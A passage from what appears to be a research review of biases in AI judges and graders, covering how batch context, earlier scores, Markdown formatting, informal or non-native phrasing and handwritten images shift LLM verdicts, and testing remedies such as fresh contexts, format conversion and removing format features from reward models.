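The prompt can also contain an earlier score for the text the judge is about to score. The judge is then like a second marker who can see the first marker's mark, which independent double marking does not allow.

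### Good and poor passages in one prompt

The closest match to the planted-essay experiments comes from research on search engines. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had AI judges score how well passages answered a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Each batch opened with passages that human assessors had already scored 3 in one version and 0 in the other. Both versions then continued with the same passages, which the humans had scored 2. The researchers ran 20 trials for each of ten queries.

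The table shows how many more points the later passages got after a poor opening than after a good one, averaged over the ten queries.

| Judge | 4 opening, 4 later | 4 opening, 8 later | 8 opening, 8 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

A positive number means contrast, which all four judges showed in the shortest batches. The two openings were three points apart on the human scale, so GPT-4's figure of 0.59 corresponds to a b of about −0.2 in the pointwise formula. Eight opening passages had more effect than four on both OpenAI judges, much as two science reports had more effect than one on Spear's teachers.

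Llama-2-70B behaved differently in longer batches of eight opening and eight later passages. Its average shift was close to zero because opposite effects cancelled out. It showed significant assimilation on five queries and significant contrast on two.

Chen and colleagues didn't have the judges score the later passages alone or after a mixed opening, so we can't tell which opening changed the scores. The first essay experiments had the same limitation. The judges are also old models, and the paper calls one of them both GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

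The researchers took their idea from a 2013 study by Scholer and colleagues, in which human assessors who started with irrelevant documents scored later ones more generously. Shokouhi and colleagues found that a highly relevant first document raised the score human assessors gave the second. Studies of how people judge search results have therefore found both contrast and assimilation, as studies of essay marking have.

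In a follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling the judge to adopt a personality. They tested ten personalities on GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, using 49 queries, and counted in how many of eight settings each personality shrank the gap between the two openings. High agreeableness shrank it in all eight settings with both Llama models and in none with GPT-3.5.

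These results are a poor basis for choosing a judge's personality. High and low neuroticism both shrank the gap in most settings with the Llama models, so the trait itself may not be the reason. The follow-up also didn't measure accuracy, and a useless judge that gave every passage the same score would have no gap.

### Neighbours in an ordinary batch

An ordinary batch rarely opens with a run of excellent items, but the other items in it still affect the verdicts. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compared verdicts on the same items in different batches. Most of the difference came from the order of the neighbouring items and the item's own place in the batch. The choice of neighbouring items accounted for 11% to 22% of it. They also edited the judge's output and found that both its earlier verdicts and the neighbours' texts contributed to the difference.

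Even a small effect on scores can change many verdicts. In Xie and Alanwar's model, an item passes if its underlying score exceeds a pass mark, and the share of changed verdicts grows with the square root of the variance that the context adds. Suppose the underlying scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is at the average. If the context accounts for 1% of the variance, about 4.5% of items will get opposite verdicts when judged in two different batches. If it accounts for 4%, about 9% will.

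Some judges change their scores much more than others when they score items in batches. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) compares the scores passages got in a batch with the scores they got alone. GPT-4o gave similar scores both ways, though it was slightly more generous at the beginning and end of a batch. Anthropic's Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro typically gave far lower scores in a batch, except to the passages at the very front.

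### Yes and no verdicts in one conversation

*AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"; Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts in a conversation change the next one. Twelve models judged 63 items, answering yes or no to whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate for a forum, or a meal was healthy. Each model judged each item in a fresh context and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their verdicts. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Each condition had ten repeats, for a total of 84,088 model calls.

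The earlier verdicts were all correct, so a history of mostly "no" was also a history of mostly bad items. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the earlier verdicts from the effect of the earlier items' quality.

Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points towards "no", but this conflicts with the paper's own formula. The bias score is the share of a target answer after the history minus its share in a fresh context. The target is "no" after a mostly "no" or balanced history, and "yes" after a mostly "yes" history. A negative score after a mostly "no" history therefore means that "no" became less common, but Temkit describes it as a move towards "no".

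| Earlier verdicts | Target answer | Average bias score | Change in "yes" by the formula | Change in "yes" by the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points | −11.3 points |
| Half and half | "no" | −0.101 | +10.1 points | −10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |

Other results in the paper support the formula. Temkit lists five forum comments, each with a bias score of −1, that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected in all ten fresh trials and accepted in all ten trials after mostly "no" verdicts. In a separate test on code, the probability that the answer would begin with "yes" started at 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B. It rose after both mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories.

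The text's interpretation is also arithmetically impossible for these two models. Their bias scores on the code items were −0.30 and −0.45 after a balanced history of 50 turns. If the "yes" rate started at about 13% or 14%, it couldn't have fallen by 30 or 45 percentage points.

If the formula is right, a history of judgments made the judges more lenient on average, raising "yes" verdicts by about nine points across the three kinds of history. The reported five-point figure combines changes in "yes" with changes in "no", so it doesn't measure a shift towards either. "Yes" was also about six points more common after mostly "no" verdicts than after mostly "yes" verdicts, which would be a small contrast effect. If the text is right instead, the same data show an assimilation effect of nearly 17 points. The detailed checks cover only two of the twelve models, but Temkit has published all the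 responses, so anyone could count them to find out whether the formula or the text is right.

Several findings don't depend on the direction. The most common verdict changed in 15.3% of the combinations of judge, item and history, although some of those changes would have happened by chance. The rate was about 29% for code and 6% for meals. Borderline items seem to be the most affected by the history. The average bias score was −0.135 for items on which the judge was highly uncertain in a fresh context, and −0.041 for items on which it always gave the same answer.

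A history of 50 turns had no more effect on the verdicts than one of five. Temkit didn't test fewer than five turns, so the effect may reach its full size earlier. The one exception was Llama 3.2 3B, which moved further after 50 turns than after five in the probability test, with both kinds of history.

Most of the shift seems to come from earlier judgments rather than from the length of the conversation. When Temkit replaced the earlier items with 50 general-knowledge questions and answers, the two models' bias scores on code shrank from −0.30 to −0.05 and from −0.45 to −0.18.

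Temkit also concludes that five one-sided turns are enough wherever they appear in a conversation. It tested histories of 50 turns, in which five turns were mostly "no" and the other 45 were balanced. The bias score was −0.36 when the five turns came at the start, −0.39 when they came at the end and −0.38 when they were spread throughout. But the same two models averaged about −0.38 after a fully balanced history, so the five one-sided turns may have added nothing.

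*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) studied a task closer to school marking. AI judges graded student work from software engineering courses either independently or in sequence, in ascending or descending order. Grades from both sequences differed significantly from the independent ones. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.37 between the ascending and independent grades and 0.53 between the two sequences. Repeated runs of the same judge, Grok, agreed better than that, so the differences weren't all chance. But we can't tell from low agreement alone whether the judge contrasted or assimilated.

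### An earlier score for the same text

The effect of showing a judge an earlier score is easier to interpret. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight AI judges score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The judges saw each text with no history, with a note that it was a revision, or with a note that also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it contained no information about the text's quality.

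The table compares the full note with no history. The column headed d gives the shift in standard deviations.

| Judge | Change in score | d | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
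| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

For every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval for the change in score was below zero. The effect was weak for code reviews and stronger for summaries, stories and factual answers. In AMEL, by contrast, code was the most affected subject, so neither study shows that judging code is generally safer or riskier.

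The judges gave lower scores after a low earlier score, which looks like assimilation but may simply be a penalty for any text that had failed before. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, because the researchers had in mind a system that sends only failed texts back for revision. If the judges were penalising failure itself, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score about as much as one of 3.9.

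The results differed between the two tasks that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined more closely. On a creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 with no history to 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. The size of the earlier score made almost no difference, which fits a penalty for failure. On a summary, the new score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier one. A straight line through those results gives about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0 and 4.2 after 3.9, compared with 4.2 without history. This looks like assimilation to the earlier score. Giving a weak text a high earlier score would be a better test, since assimilation should then raise the new score and a penalty for failure should not.

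Scores within one response can also affect one another. When GPT-4 scored a text on several criteria in a 2024 study by Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, its score for one criterion pulled the next score towards it.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on the summary. Requiring GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion before scoring increased the loss from 0.43 to 0.63 points. A warning to disregard the earlier score removed the apparent assimilation, since the size of that score no longer mattered, but the loss was still 0.46 points.

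The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. On 219 messages, a wrong earlier label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. But on 222 other messages, which an earlier system had misclassified, GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% without the old label and only 22.5% with it, despite the warning. Warnings about contrast had not helped human raters. The warning seems to have helped GPT-4.1 more, but it concerned a different effect.

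### Fresh contexts and mixed order

Of these remedies, only a fresh context for each item is certain to remove the influence of earlier items. The nearest equivalent for human raters is a long break, such as the overnight gap in the German grant interviews.

Judging each item in a fresh context takes more computation, because the judge has to process the instructions again every time. Xie and Alanwar say that caching the instructions, so that the model processes them once and reuses them, avoids most of this extra computation. They recommend judging ambiguous items alone and checking batched verdicts against single ones. Temkit also suggests giving fresh contexts to uncertain items first, since those shifted most. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* recommends a fresh session for each batch, which takes less computation but still lets items within a batch influence one another.

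Temkit recommends that batches mix items that should pass with items that should fail, but the experiment behind this advice doesn't support it. Three judges worked through the 21 items on each subject in one conversation. When the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, "no" verdicts became more common as the conversation went on. An unbiased judge would have produced the same pattern, as Temkit acknowledges in an appendix. There was no such rise in mixed order, but an unbiased judge wouldn't have shown one either. The average bias score was further from zero in mixed order (−0.116) than in sorted order (−0.015).

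Judging a batch several times in different orders helps, but only partly. When Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict over nine orders, 52% to 60% of the changed verdicts remained. This roughly fits their square-root rule, by which the share of changed verdicts that remains is about the square root of the share of variance that remains. Using nine orders removes about eight-ninths of the variance due to order and place, but none of the variance due to which items share the prompt. If that second source accounts for 11% to 22% of the total variance, then 21% to 31% of the total remains, and about 46% to 55% of the changed verdicts should remain.

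By the same reasoning, a developer who repeats the judging should also move items between batches, so each item gets new neighbours. Shuffling also helped in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*. When the researchers divided a list into small batches without shuffling it, scores peaked at the start of each batch, so a passage could gain points just because a new batch began there.

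### Scored reference examples

Model essays didn't prevent contrast effects in human raters, but scored examples might still make an AI judge more accurate. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* tests this on 1,753 questions, each with four responses. The judge scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and it was right if the best response got the highest score.

When GPT-5.4 scored each response once, it was right on 71.7% of the questions if it saw no example, 72.4% if it saw a good response as the example and 73.8% if it saw a poor one. These gains are small, and each figure has a margin of error of about two points. An example from a different category of question did as well as a good one from the same category, so any benefit probably comes from the judge applying its scale more consistently. A poor example made little difference when the judge scored every response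 eight times and averaged the results, because averaging had already removed most of the random variation that an example might have reduced. Accuracy was then 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a poor one.

Studies of student work also found little benefit from graded examples. In *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (2024), adding scored essays to the prompt slightly improved an AI judge's agreement with human scores, and one example worked better than several. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), six models graded bioinformatics assignments about equally accurately whether they were given a rubric, graded examples or both.

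None of these studies tested whether examples make a judge less sensitive to a changing history. The experiment with four responses could hardly have shown this, because the same example preceded all four. If a poor example made the judge more generous, all four scores would tend to rise and the same response would usually win. A fixed example is therefore fairer than a history that varies between students, although it could still change who passes if the pass mark is fixed.

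### The missing essay experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an AI judge scores the same essay after good essays and after poor ones. Chen and colleagues used this design with search passages. The software engineering study used student work, but it compared whole sequences instead of placing the same piece after good and poor ones.

The experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could have the judge score some of the school essays from ASAP after five good essays, after five poor ones, after a mixed set and in a fresh context. Comparing the mixed set with the fresh context would show whether any history makes the judge more lenient, as AMEL's formula implies. Comparing the good and poor sets with the mixed one would show which of them changes the score. Researchers should run all four conditions both in a single prompt and in a conversation, since the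 results may differ.

With an AI judge, researchers can also change the earlier scores without changing the earlier essays, which would separate two influences that MacPherson's experiment couldn't. The same good essays would appear with high scores in some conversations and low scores in others, and so would the same poor essays. If the judge contrasts each essay with the quality of earlier ones, good essays should lower the next score regardless of the scores shown with them. High scores should raise the next score, regardless of the quality of the earlier essays, if the judge assimilates to those scores.

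The number of different planted essays would matter more than the number of repeated calls. Suppose the difference between an essay's scores in two conditions has a standard deviation half that of the essays' scores. Researchers would then need about 120 planted essays for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.13 standard deviations, the size of the more typical effect in the Chinese examination. They would need only about 15 to detect a shift of 0.40, the effect of nine high scores in a row in that examination.

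Five extreme essays would still be a poor guide to ordinary marking. A second experiment could use long piles in random order, with the same planted essays at different positions. It could also repeat each pile with a warning or with scored model essays at the top of the prompt. Trained raters could mark some of the same piles for direct comparison with the AI judges. AMEL also lacks a human comparison, which Temkit names as a limitation.

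## Experiments that change the formatting but not the content AI judges see

For an AI judge that reads typed text, the nearest equivalent of a copied essay is the same answer in plain prose and in Markdown. Chatbots often write in Markdown, which formats text with symbols. Hash signs start a heading, asterisks make words bold and hyphens begin list items. A chat window turns the symbols into formatting, but a judge usually receives the symbols themselves.

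An unbiased judge should score both versions the same, or call a tie if it sees them side by side. Keeping everything else equal is difficult. A paragraph that becomes a list may lose its linking words and get shorter, and a judge could then prefer it for its brevity. The strictest method is to write the Markdown version first and delete only the symbols. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to produce 500 pairs this way, and a program to check that no symbols remained in the plain versions. This keeps the words the same, but the plain version may read badly, because nobody writing prose would leave a series of unmarked list items.

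### Five judges and fifty questions

Soumik gave five AI judges pairs of answers to 50 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, with the same content. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could choose either answer or call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so it ranges from −1 (always prose) to +1 (always Markdown).

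| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
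| All subjects | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

If a judge never calls a tie, a score of +0.76 means that it chose Markdown 88% of the time, which corresponds to a formatting term of about 2 in the pairwise formula. To have an even chance with this judge, a plain answer would need to be good enough to beat its rival 88% of the time with an unbiased judge.

The same judges' position bias never exceeded 0.04. However, the position test used identical answers, while the formatting test gave judges a difference on which to base a choice, so the contrast between the two biases is less striking.

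The averages also combine results that differ widely between subjects. GPT-4o's +0.10 combines a preference for Markdown in mathematics with a preference for prose in creative writing. In creative writing, the closest of the five subjects to school essays, the average across the judges is only +0.06. These figures are rough, because each judge gave 20 verdicts per subject, but they suggest that a judge with a strong preference for Markdown in technical answers may show little of it when marking essays.

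Soumik doesn't report how long the two versions were, and length affects some of these judges. In a separate test, they compared answers averaging 64 words with padded versions averaging 178. Llama (+0.44), Gemini Pro (+0.40) and Gemini Flash (+0.24) preferred the longer answers, GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12). If the Markdown versions were longer, length may explain part of the Llama and Gemini results. It can't explain Claude's +0.68, because Claude's preference for shorter answers is far too weak to produce that result even if the Markdown versions were shorter. Llama's preference for length was slightly larger than its preference for formatting, although Soumik calls formatting the largest bias in every judge.

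All five judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The five judges also compared the answers side by side, and might have shown a smaller preference if they had scored one answer at a time.

### Do people prefer Markdown too?

A preference for Markdown is a bias only if the formatting doesn't make the answer better. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each looked at 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. One chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, an average of 57%. On the same pairs, Gemini Pro chose Markdown 97% of the time, Gemini Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

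Counting ties makes Llama's choices look closer to the two people's than they were. Llama chose prose for only 3% of the pairs. Excluding ties, it chose Markdown about 96% of the time, while GPT-4o chose Markdown 57% of the time, the same as the human average.

Two people can't represent readers in general, and one of them had designed the study. Soumik excluded the choices of a third volunteer, who picked the first answer all 30 times. Soumik calculates a 13-point margin of error as if the 60 choices were independent, but they came from two people reading the same 30 pairs. The two people also saw headings and bold type on a screen, whereas the AI judges received this formatting as hash signs and asterisks.

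Still, the 40-point gap between Gemini Pro and the human average would disappear only if other readers liked Markdown far more than these two did. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance, which suggests that neither format was clearly better for most answers.

Soumik doesn't break the human choices down by subject. Numbered steps and code blocks probably help most in technical answers, where the judges' preference was also strongest. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real advantage there. The two people may also have preferred Markdown for mathematics and prose for stories, which would average out to almost no preference.

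### Informal and ungrammatical essays

Few students write essays in Markdown, but their spelling, grammar and tone vary widely. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether these differences affect scores when the content stays correct. They wrote 20 argumentative essays, 20 solutions to mathematics problems and 20 answers to programming tasks. They then rewrote each one three times, once with grammar and spelling errors, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers.

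Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all 240 texts from 1 to 10. The essays lost points despite instructions in the prompt to assess only the content and not to deduct points for grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

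All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of twelve comparisons was significant, with Qwen scoring mathematics solutions 0.40 points lower when they used non-native phrasing. The average change in these two subjects was about 0.07 points for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

Jadhav and colleagues attribute the difference to how subjective the task is. A judge can check that x = 4 however the student words it, but it has to form an overall view of an argument. The scale may also have hidden a small bias in the mathematics results, since most solutions got nearly full marks. Rewriting may damage an argument more than an equation, because an informal essay can make the same points less precisely. The researchers didn't have independent graders check that the rewritten essays were equally good.

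Llama's published loss for informal essays is 4.25 standard deviations, measured by the spread of the losses rather than the spread of the essays' scores. It means that nearly every informal essay lost about two points. The German comparison of handwriting and print used the same kind of unit, so we can't compare either figure with the human averages of 0.38 standard deviations for spelling errors and 0.56 for grammar.

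Grammar and spelling errors lowered the AI judges' scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or 3% to 7% of the range. In Russell and Tao's follow-up study, correcting the spelling of printed essays raised human markers' scores by about 0.8 points on a scale from 4 to 20, or 5% of the range. The two sets of essays didn't contain the same number of errors, and the human gain wasn't statistically significant, so the comparison shows only that the effects are of a similar order of magnitude.

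Like the AI judges, human raters who were supposed to score only the content marked errors down. The human experiments didn't test informal language or non-native phrasing, which lowered the AI judges' scores the most.

### Handwriting as an image

Some AI judges can read a scan or photograph of a handwritten page. An untidy page could lower their scores, as it can with human raters, either because the model misreads the writing or because the page looks careless.

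A model that answers questions instead of grading students can only have the first problem, because it has no student's work to mark down. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models questions from standard tests, both as typed text and as images of the same text. Changing the font in the images moved accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. Inverted colours and a typewriter-style font had little effect. The 47-point change was the largest among many combinations of model and test, so the usual loss was smaller.

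Images cause problems besides misreading. Sun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 wrong answers and found that models wrote responses 5 to 19 times shorter when the question was an image, often skipping the working. The share of words a model misread was only weakly related to its accuracy (a correlation of 0.24). An AI judge may therefore also check a scanned answer less thoroughly. Some models still did well with images. GPT-5.2 solved 96% of school mathematics problems from typed text and 97% from images in an ordinary font.

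Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?*, tested a task closer to marking. They had 43 people copy out mathematics solutions containing deliberate mistakes, and asked models to find the mistakes. Replacing the handwriting with an image of print helped only slightly on average, whereas giving the models typed text instead of an image helped much more. Having to read from an image seems to have hindered these models, which are now old, more than the handwriting did.

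### Reading errors that reach the grade

*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how errors in reading handwriting affect grades. Six models transcribed 513 handwritten homework solutions from a university course on electrical circuits. GPT-5.1 then graded each transcription, along with accurate transcriptions that experts had checked. Because GPT-5.1 never saw the handwriting, any loss of grading accuracy must come from misreading, not from the look of the page.

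| Source of the transcription | Solutions with a reading error | Grades with exactly the expert's deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | none (reference) | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37.6% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 61.7% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.4% | 56.9% |

Grades based on the best transcriptions were almost as accurate as those based on the experts' transcriptions, even though more than a third of the solutions contained a reading error. Accuracy fell by 17.5 points with the worst transcriptions. Only 8% to 20% of reading errors led to a wrong grade. Those that did mostly deprived students of marks they deserved, because a misread symbol can turn correct working into a mistake.

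A transcription error could make an essay look worse or better than it is. The model might misread a word so that it looks like a spelling mistake, or it might correct a real mistake while transcribing, as Russell and Tao's typist did.

*Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Perš, Muhovič and colleagues, 2026) found that a model occasionally invented an answer where a student had written nothing. The researchers added a step that first checks which questions the student answered. With this and other safeguards, grades from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro differed from the lecturer's by about 8 points out of 100 on average, and were neither noticeably generous nor harsh. But the study covered a single quiz in a class of about 15, and it had no typed copies of the answers to show how much of the difference was due to handwriting.

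Rechecking a few pages can undo much of the effect of reading errors on grades. In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 check every solution that had lost marks for likely reading errors. A teaching assistant regraded the doubtful cases and GPT-5.1 regraded the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's transcriptions, the share of exactly correct grades rose from 69.9% to 74.4%, and the assistant regraded only 3.3% of the solutions.

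### Neat and messy copies

None of these studies had a model score neat and messy copies of the same answer, as the human experiments did with raters. Such a test could separate misreading from a preference for tidy pages. The model would score scans of both copies, then transcribe each scan, and finally score the two transcriptions in fresh contexts. Suppose the neat and messy scans get 14 and 12 marks, and their transcriptions get 14 and 13. Misreading would then explain one of the two lost marks and the look of the page the other. (This assumes that the model reads equally well when it transcribes and when it grades.)

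Researchers would need to score each copy several times. Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, found that between 50% and 64% of a model's marks changed at least once in five runs on the same scans. They had trained the models on one examiner's marks, and the best model agreed with that examiner more closely than human markers agreed with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.73 against 0.55). Such training could teach a model the examiner's bias against untidy pages, in which case high agreement with the examiner would be weak evidence that the model marks fairly.

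### Instructions and reasoning

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore style. Jadhav and colleagues included such instructions in every prompt and conclude from their essay results that they fail. Without a comparison to prompts that lacked the instructions, we can't tell how much they helped, and the losses might have been much larger without them. Soumik recommends telling judges to disregard formatting but didn't test this.

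Soumik tested asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict. This lowered the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude. It also made some judges more favourable to longer answers. GPT-4o's score for length rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06.

Swapping the order of the answers changed the preference for Markdown by at most 0.06, as expected, because an answer keeps its formatting when it changes places. A prompt that combined the swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's preference for Markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who checks only agreement with human preferences could therefore miss a formatting bias.

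Training seemed to work better for the few raters who compared handwritten and printed versions of the same essays. A developer could imitate this comparison by showing the AI judge several answers, each in two styles with the same score. Neither Soumik nor Jadhav and colleagues tried this.

### One plain format

Converting every answer to one format is the counterpart of typing up handwritten essays. Soumik recommends this too, again without a test.

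Reward models provide indirect evidence. They are trained to score answers, usually so that a chatbot can learn from the scores. In *SteerRM*, Sun and colleagues tested six of them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct with incorrect answers in various formats. When both answers had the same format, the models preferred the correct one 74% of the time on average. This rose to 88% when the correct answer had the better formatting and fell to 46%, below chance, when the incorrect one did.

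If formatting favoured the correct answer in half of a developer's pairs and the incorrect one in the other half, the models would pick the correct answer about 67% of the time. Putting all the answers in one format should raise this to about 74%, assuming that formatting is the only difference between the groups of pairs and that converting the answers loses no information.

Conversion sometimes loses information. Tables are hard to follow as running text, and in some programming languages the indentation changes what the code does. When the models in *Reading, Not Thinking* transcribed programming tasks from images and then worked from the transcriptions, several solved none of the tasks. Sun and colleagues suspect the transcriptions had lost the indentation.

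A stronger objection is that formatting can be part of what makes an answer good. Numbered steps help someone who is following a recipe or repairing a bicycle, so a judge should give them a higher score there. When layout matters, a developer can have the judge score the content from a plain version and the layout from the original, then decide how much the layout score should count.

### Statistical style control

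An analyst who already has the verdicts can estimate the effect of formatting, which is the appearance term in the pairwise formula, and subtract it. Suppose a formatted answer beats a plain one 73% of the time, a lead of 1.0 in log-odds. If formatting adds 1.5 to the log-odds with this judge, then with both answers in the same format, the answer that had been winning would trail by 0.5 and win only about 38% of the time.

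The 1.5 is difficult to estimate. As with position, an analyst can't separate the effect of formatting from that of quality if one chatbot always uses Markdown and another never does. Even when both vary their formatting, their more careful answers may have more headings. The estimate would then include some of the effect of quality, and subtracting it would penalise good answers.

Pairs like Soumik's can avoid this problem because their content is equal by design, so any preference must come from the format. But a single correction for each judge wouldn't be enough. Claude's preference was +1.00 in mathematics and zero in creative writing, so a correction based on its average would be too small for mathematics and too large for creative writing.

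Soumik cites a similar correction for length, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, but didn't include it among the remedies tested.

### Removing format features from a reward model

*SteerRM* changes the reward model's internal processing rather than the answers. Each layer of the model represents a text as lists of numbers in which formatting and content are mixed together. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates these lists into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and can translate them back. Many features have a recognisable meaning. For example, Sun and colleagues found one that responds to the asterisks around bold text.

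They ran their 500 pairs through each reward model and measured how much more active each feature was for Markdown than for plain text. They ranked the features by the average difference divided by its spread, which favors features that respond both strongly and consistently. They then set the ten highest-ranking features to zero whenever the model scored an answer, which doesn't require retraining the model.

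| Pairs on RM-Bench | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has better formatting | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Same formatting | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Incorrect answer has better formatting | 46.2% | 53.5% |

On average across the six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on pairs where formatting had been misleading and fell by 5.1 points on pairs where it had helped. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of pair shrank from 42 points to 30. Overall accuracy rose by only about half a point. On an even mixture of the two kinds, the gain is about one point, compared with the seven points that a single format might bring.

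Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which did much worse. They subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the model's internal numbers, without an autoencoder. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, presumably because the subtraction also removed information about content.

Removing features can also overcorrect a bias. Sun and colleagues took the ten features they had chosen for one reward model, Skywork, and removed them from another, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose from 34% to 62% where the incorrect answer had better formatting, but fell from 92% to 54% where the correct answer did. Its bias had reversed, because it now did better when the correct answer had the worse formatting, and its overall accuracy dropped from 66.5% to 60.0%.

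The method needs access to the model's internal numbers and a suitable autoencoder, so a developer who can only send prompts to a commercial judge can't use it. Sun and colleagues also tested it only on models that output a single score, not on judges that write out a verdict.

Removing the features associated with a style may work for more than Markdown. Adding polite phrases to incorrect answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing the features associated with politeness raised it to 66.0%. For essay marking, a test with informal language and non-native phrasing would be more useful.

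## Judging side by side and judging one at a time

Soumik's AI judges compared Markdown and plain answers side by side, which may have strengthened their preference for Markdown. The same could happen to people in comparative judgement. Seeing two texts together could help a rater or an AI judge notice which is better, but it could also draw attention to whatever differs most visibly, such as handwriting or tone.

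### Why examiners compare scripts

One of the two main arguments for comparative judgement is that people find relative choices easier than absolute ones. In *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, Leech and Chambers (2022) cite earlier work by Pollitt and Crisp for this view. A rater may struggle to decide whether an essay deserves 12 or 13 out of 20, yet see at once that it is better than another essay.

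The other argument is that comparison removes differences in severity between raters. If a severe rater would give two essays 9 and 11, and a lenient rater would give them 13 and 15, both choose the second essay, because each rater's severity affects both essays equally. A dislike of untidy handwriting doesn't cancel out when only one essay is untidy, so the appearance term stays in the pairwise formula.

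Exam boards have also tried the method for setting grade boundaries. Examiners compare scripts from two years without seeing the marks, which helps the board decide whether one year's paper was harder. Both experiments that put altered scripts through comparative judgement come from research on this use.

### Scripts with blanks and bad handwriting

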